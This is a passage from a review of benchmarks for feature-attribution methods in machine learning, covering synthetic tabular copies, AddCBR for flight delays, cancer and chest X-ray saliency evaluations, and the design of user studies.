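One explanation is that no existing suite fits every need. Domeniconi and colleagues wanted to know whether maps capture fine detail, and object that earlier synthetic benchmarks such as FunnyBirds focus on whole parts of an object. That objection is reasonable, because a map can identify the right wing of a bird and still blur its outline. Katakam's case is less convincing. Katakam writes that synthetic benchmarks with known answers are less common for tables than for images and that AGOP-IxG's generators fill the gap, but XAI-Bench, OpenXAI and XAI-Units already had synthetic tables. None has the same combination of three classes and a full set of scores for each row, but they could still have provided an additional test.

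The other explanation is that researchers choose tests that suit their methods. AGOP-IxG filters out noise, and most of the features in its benchmark are noise. RefineCAM produces small maps, which ARCC favours. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, divides an image into regions of similar colour and shape before estimating their Shapley values. One of its main tests measures how well the highlighted area overlaps with the object's outline. Regions that follow edges have an advantage on this test even if the network relies on only part of the object, or on the background. Rashid and colleagues also tested how the model's output changed as they added and removed regions, and had 20 people compare the explanations.

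This can happen without bad faith, because someone who thinks noise is the main problem with gradients will naturally design both a filter and a test for noise. Both explanations probably apply to RefineCAM, since its developers needed detailed masks and then relied on a metric that favours their method. The lack of a suitable suite explains less for AGOP-IxG, because the method runs in a fraction of a second and Katakam could easily have tried it on someone else's tables.

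A new benchmark is more convincing when its developers also run their new method on an older suite built by other people, using settings chosen in advance. If the method leads on both, the new benchmark probably did not create the advantage. If it leads only on the new one, the developers should find out which condition makes the difference, such as the number of irrelevant features, and report that the lead applies under that condition.

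## Choosing a method for a real application

A team with a working model has a narrower problem than someone who develops attribution methods. It needs one method that helps particular people make a particular decision. A sensible order of work is:

1. State the decision that the attribution will serve.
2. Find a suite with similar data and a similar type of model, and use its results to draw up a shortlist.
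3. Build a synthetic copy of the team's own data.
4. Compare the shortlisted methods on the copy, where the team can calculate correct attributions.
5. Test the best one or two methods with the people who will use them.

The last step takes the most work per method, so the earlier steps should leave few methods to test. Liu and colleagues consider human trials the only foolproof way to evaluate explanations and want XAI-Bench to expose failures before the trials begin.

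### State the decision

When a bank refuses a loan, several people may look at the attribution for different reasons.

| Decision | Question for the attribution | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant decides whether to dispute the refusal | What set this application apart from a typical one? | Agreement with contributions relative to a typical applicant |
| A developer decides whether to retrain the model | Which features does the model use, rightly or wrongly? | Detection of a shortcut planted in a second model |
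| A loan officer decides whether to overrule the model | Is this prediction likely to be wrong? | Whether officers catch more of the model's mistakes |

For the applicant, Liu and colleagues recommend interventional Shapley values, because the question is what the model did. The loan officer may not need an attribution. The model's confidence might reveal likely mistakes just as well, so the bank should test that too.

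The team should also decide in advance what results would lead it to show users no attribution. Otherwise, it will probably give them the highest-scoring method, even if its score is low.

### Draw up a shortlist

A benchmark needs to match the application's model as well as its data. OpenXAI includes loan data, but its pre-trained models are logistic regressions and neural networks. If the bank uses boosted decision trees, hardly any of OpenXAI's ranking would apply. Most of the gradient methods on its leaderboards won't run on the bank's model, and OpenXAI's SHAP results come from KernelSHAP, while the bank would probably use TreeSHAP.

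For images, *Saliency-Bench* (2023) supplies data sets and code for measuring both faithfulness and alignment with reference regions. For text, Dhaini and colleagues include annotated data for three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *XBench* (2025) covers chest X-rays, but its seven models are all vision-language models, which learn from paired images and text, so it doesn't cover the type of model used by a hospital with an ordinary image classifier.

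A team can still use a benchmark that only partly matches its application to rule out methods that fail basic checks. It should keep several of the remaining methods, because their ranking may change on the team's own data.

### Copy the data: the wine example

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the next step on a public table of wines, which has 11 continuous features and a quality rating from 0 to 10. They proceeded as follows:

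1. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculate the covariance matrix of the real rows.
2. Draw new rows from a multivariate Gaussian with that covariance matrix.
3. Label each new row from the real wines that resemble it most. With three neighbours rated 5, 6 and 7, for example, the new wine would get a 6.
4. Check how closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Train a model on the copy, calculate its true Shapley values and score the attribution methods.

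They checked the fit with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It averaged 0.20 for the features and was 0.23 for the ratings, which Liu and colleagues call a good fit.

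Even these low divergences can reflect clear differences between the real and copied rows. For example, a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" in 76% of the real rows and 24% of the copied ones has a divergence of 0.20. Some software, including the Python library SciPy, returns the square root of the divergence. If the published figures are square roots, 0.20 corresponds to a smaller but still visible difference, such as 62% against 38%.

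The check also looks at each feature separately. Shuffling each column of the real table independently would destroy all the correlations between features, but every feature would still get a perfect 0.

Liu and colleagues' other check is more useful. They trained three types of model separately on the copy and the real data, explained them on the same real test rows, and found consistently small differences between the explanations. A team that repeats this check needs a baseline for judging whether a difference is small, such as the difference between the explanations of two models trained on the real data with different random seeds.

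The table gives their 2021 results for decision trees on the wine copy and a similar copy of a forest-fire data set. Higher is better throughout. The table omits L2X and breakDown, which matched the wine data's true Shapley values less closely than random scores did.

| Method | Wine, true Shapley values | Wine, faithfulness | Wine, ROAR | Fires, true Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.945 | 0.528 | 0.549 | – |
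| SHAP | 0.825 | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.368 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| MAPLE | 0.685 | 0.034 | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| Random control | 0.004 | −0.007 | 0.698 | 0.012 |

A wine producer who wants observational Shapley values should choose SHAPR. SHAP's lead of 0.006 in faithfulness is no reason to prefer it, since the standard deviations are far larger, at 0.045 and 0.032. LIME scores worse than SHAP in every column, so the producer could drop it. LIME matches the true Shapley values better than MAPLE on the wine data but worse on the fire data. This is a good reason to compare methods on a copy of one's own data instead of relying on a ranking from another dataset.

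### What the copy loses

A Gaussian copy keeps the means, variances and correlations of the features and loses most other structure. A concentration can't be negative, but if its standard deviation equals its mean, it will be negative in 16% of the copy's rows. If one feature is the square of another that is symmetric around zero, their correlation is 0 and they are independent in the copy. Rare cases disappear, and categories such as a loan's purpose don't fit a Gaussian.

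The labels also change, because averaging over neighbours smooths out sharp thresholds, and a simulated row far from the real data gets its label from wines that barely resemble it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real data.

For a team with a working model, the most serious drawback is that the procedure trains a new model instead of using the team's own. The team can avoid this by skipping the labels and running its model on the simulated rows. The labels are not needed because true Shapley values depend only on the model and the distribution of the features. With 11 features, the calculation covers 2,048 subsets per row. The resulting values are exact for the team's model, but only for the Gaussian version of its data.

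With a copy, the bank can also test how the methods would perform if the data shifted, which it can't do with the real table. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this by changing the covariance matrix. For example, the bank could strengthen the correlation between income and savings and check whether its preferred method still ranks first.

### Confidential data and AddCBR

For organisations that can't give their data to outside evaluators, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) propose a data generator in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*. They tested it on a model that predicts take-off delays, using records of 7.6 million European flights with 42 features.

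They grouped similar flights into six clusters with clearly different average delays and picked 300 real flights from each. They made 100 altered copies of each flight, adding noise to the continuous features and leaving the categorical ones, such as airports, unchanged. Each copy got a random delay from its cluster's range, which produced a table of 180,000 rows.

The average divergence for the continuous features was about 0.10. Islam and colleagues count this as an improvement on the 0.20 for the wine data, but the data sets differ, and noisy copies of real rows naturally have distributions similar to those of the originals.

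The privacy protection looks weak. The noise has a mean of zero, so anyone who can pick out the 100 copies of one flight can average them and recover its original values to within about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The unchanged airports would help identify the copies. A data owner should try this attack before releasing such a table.

For reference answers, Islam and colleagues use a method called AddCBR, short for additive case-based reasoning. It predicts a flight's delay as the average delay of the three most similar flights. To judge similarity, it weights each feature by its overall importance $\omega_j$ in an XGBoost model, which is a set of boosted decision trees. It then divides the predicted delay $\hat y$ among the features:

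$$\phi_j = \gamma\,x_j\omega_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\hat y}{\sum_k x_k\omega_k}.$$

Suppose a flight has two features with values 2 and 4 and importances 0.5 and 0.25, and a predicted delay of 12 minutes. Each value times its importance is 1, so $\gamma$ is 6 and each feature gets 6 minutes.

SHAP's feature rankings agreed slightly more with AddCBR's than LIME's did, averaging 0.852 compared with 0.844 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The standard deviations were almost 0.04.

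A separate test multiplied feature values by two to six and recorded how much the XGBoost prediction changed. Changing SHAP's top five features changed the prediction by 27.0% on average, compared with 16.0% for its bottom five. The gap was much smaller for LIME, at 20.8% and 18.2%. This is better evidence for SHAP because it doesn't depend on AddCBR.

AddCBR is a poor reference answer because it relies on XGBoost's importances, which are never negative. Suppose the delay in minutes is $10 + 3a - 2b$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so the prediction is 10 minutes. With importances of 0.6 and 0.4, AddCBR gives each feature 5 minutes, although $b$ shortened the delay by 6, so a method that correctly reports the effect of $b$ would look wrong when compared with AddCBR.

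The scores can also depend on units. Recording a feature in seconds instead of minutes multiplies $x_j$ by 60 but does not change the feature's importance in a tree model. Islam and colleagues also note that they have not defined AddCBR for neural networks.

### Head and neck cancer

Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, compared methods on their own medical model, without using a synthetic copy. The model uses a CT scan, a PET scan and a mask outlining the tumours to estimate the risk that a patient's cancer will return. They trained it on 488 patients and tested it on 163. It ranked pairs of patients correctly by risk about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

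They ran 13 attribution methods from Captum and scored them with 24 metrics, mostly from Quantus, using LATEC's extensions for 3D scans. They then averaged the ranks within each property, as in LATEC. These are the average ranks for six of the methods, where 1 is best and 13 is worst:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
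| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |

Ma and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because both rank well on faithfulness and plausibility, but Integrated Gradients was also the least robust of all 13 methods. Expected Gradients, which Klein and colleagues recommend as a first choice, came twelfth on faithfulness. A team that followed that recommendation would have picked a method that did poorly on its own model, at least by these metrics.

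The faithfulness ranks are unreliable, however, because the ten metrics behind them agreed no better than chance. The published standard deviations across the ten metrics range from 3.5 to 5.0, and random ranks from 1 to 13 would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. The faithfulness ranks also average only 5.9. Thirteen ranks without ties must average 7, as they do for the other three properties, so some of the metrics probably gave several methods the same rank.

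The plausibility scores measure how well a map matches the tumour outline, but the model received that outline as part of its input. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT multiply a measure of the model's sensitivity to each input value by the difference between that value and a reference. When the reference is all zeros, the outline makes this difference larger inside the tumour. The two methods could therefore highlight the tumour even if the model made little use of it. Scoring the input itself in place of a map, as XAI-TRIS does, would show how much of the two methods' lead comes from this effect.

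### Chest X-rays

A radiologist who wants to know where to look needs a map that points to the disease, so agreement with other radiologists is a fair test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) introduces CheXlocalize, a benchmark for this test. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely radiologists agree.

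Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, and Grad-CAM generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than the other radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% worse. The overlap gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM was 76.2% worse, but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) its overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'.

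Accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate maps. The networks detected support devices such as tubes almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the highest point of the map was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. A developer needs to know which, because the model may be using other parts of the image, but a radiologist looking for the device can't rely on the map in either case.

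A hospital might instead hope that staff will notice a mistake when a map looks strange. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tests an automatic version of this idea. The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and examined 303,768 decisions by each network, there and at hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi.

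For every map, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, this ratio, which they call enrichment, is 1.5. They then measured how often a correct alarm scored higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The results for the convolutional network were:

| Warning signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
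|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Distance from the decision threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The distance from the threshold, a simple measure of the model's confidence, did better than enrichment at every site. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector tuned at NIH lowered its score in Hanoi by 0.023, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the alarms cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%.

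Enrichment is a crude summary of a map, because maps for false alarms and correct findings about the heart both highlight the chest. A radiologist can see whether the map covers the right part of the chest, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this automatic check but weaker evidence against showing maps to radiologists.

### Climate data

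Climate researchers often use neural networks to find which regions contributed to a forecast. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) introduced a way to generate regression benchmarks for this use. The output is a sum of functions, one for each input, so the correct attribution for an input is the value of its function. If sea temperatures in three regions add 5, −2 and 1 millimetres to a rainfall forecast, those values are the correct attributions.

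They found that Gradient and SmoothGrad may be suitable for estimating how sensitive the output is to each input, but warned that sensitivity is not the same as attribution. These methods could show where a small amount of warming would change the forecast most, but not which region made this year's forecast high.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes an image benchmark for convolutional networks, released by the same group. The benchmark tests whether a method recovers the sign of each pattern's contribution, which a plain mask can't test. The network classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly, and Mamalakis and colleagues argue that comparing methods with the ground truth is fair only when the network is this accurate. On real climate data, even this accuracy wouldn't be enough,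 because neighbouring parts of the ocean have similar temperatures and a network could use one in place of another.

### Test with the people who will use it

A benchmark can show which method is more accurate by some definition, but not whether using that method improves people's decisions. To find out, the team should randomly assign users or cases to three conditions: the case alone, the case with the model's prediction, and the case with the prediction and the attribution. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the attribution.

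A fourth condition could show users an attribution from a different case, as a random control. If it improves decisions as much as the correct attribution does, users aren't benefiting from the information in the scores. The team also has to test a lower-ranked method alongside the top-ranked one to learn whether the benchmark's ranking matters to users.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. The results were promising: accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and reading time fell by about 25%. But the radiologists had already seen the scans when they got the maps, and a second look alone could have improved both accuracy and speed. The maps may also have revealed the model's answer. A better design would show half of the scans with maps first and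 leave several weeks between readings.

Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. A user test should therefore include cases that the model gets wrong, with separate results for those cases.

Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without attributions, users accept 85% of its correct predictions and reject half of its wrong ones, so they make 68 + 10 = 78 correct decisions. With persuasive attributions, they accept 95% of the correct predictions but reject only a fifth of the wrong ones, so they make 76 + 4 = 80. Overall accuracy has risen, but users now catch 4 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10, which would be worse for a bank that employs loan officers to catch mistakes.

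The test also has to be large enough. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% takes about 900 independent decisions per condition, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so a test that collects several from each person needs more. A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

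Asking users whether they like the explanations is easier than testing whether the attributions improve their decisions. Dhaini and colleagues had 20 people rate their toolkit, and the average scores were above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. This suggests that people find the software usable, but the ratings don't measure its effect on their decisions.

### Have suites changed what teams choose?

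The cancer study is the clearest case here of a team using these tools to choose a method. Ma and colleagues followed LATEC's approach, running Captum and Quantus on their own model, but reached a different recommendation. They also moved away from the Grad-CAM and attention maps used with earlier models for this cancer, one of which Ma had helped to develop. They recommend methods for research and report no clinical use.

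CheXlocalize has influenced research in other ways. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explaining chest X-ray model, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which tests multimodal language models, use the radiologists' outlines from CheXlocalize to evaluate models. *XBench* cites the CheXlocalize results as a reason for building another benchmark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported the findings to a wider audience. None of these publications shows that a hospital adopted or rejected an attribution method because of the benchmark.

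*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to ranking explanation methods in climate science, cites both geoscience benchmarks, but the citations don't show that either benchmark changed a climate researcher's choice of method. Islam and colleagues cite XAI-Bench and use its test of fit to check their data, but the benchmark didn't affect which attribution methods they compared.

Many developers seem to skip quantitative evaluation. A review by Mainali and Weber, cited by Islam and colleagues, found that 81% of works describing machine-learning applications as explainable did not evaluate their explanations quantitatively. The review covers published work, so it is weak evidence of what companies do internally.

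Teams could provide better evidence with very little extra effort. Before the comparison, they could write down which method they would use without it. Afterwards, they could publish the results, the method they deployed and the reason for any change.
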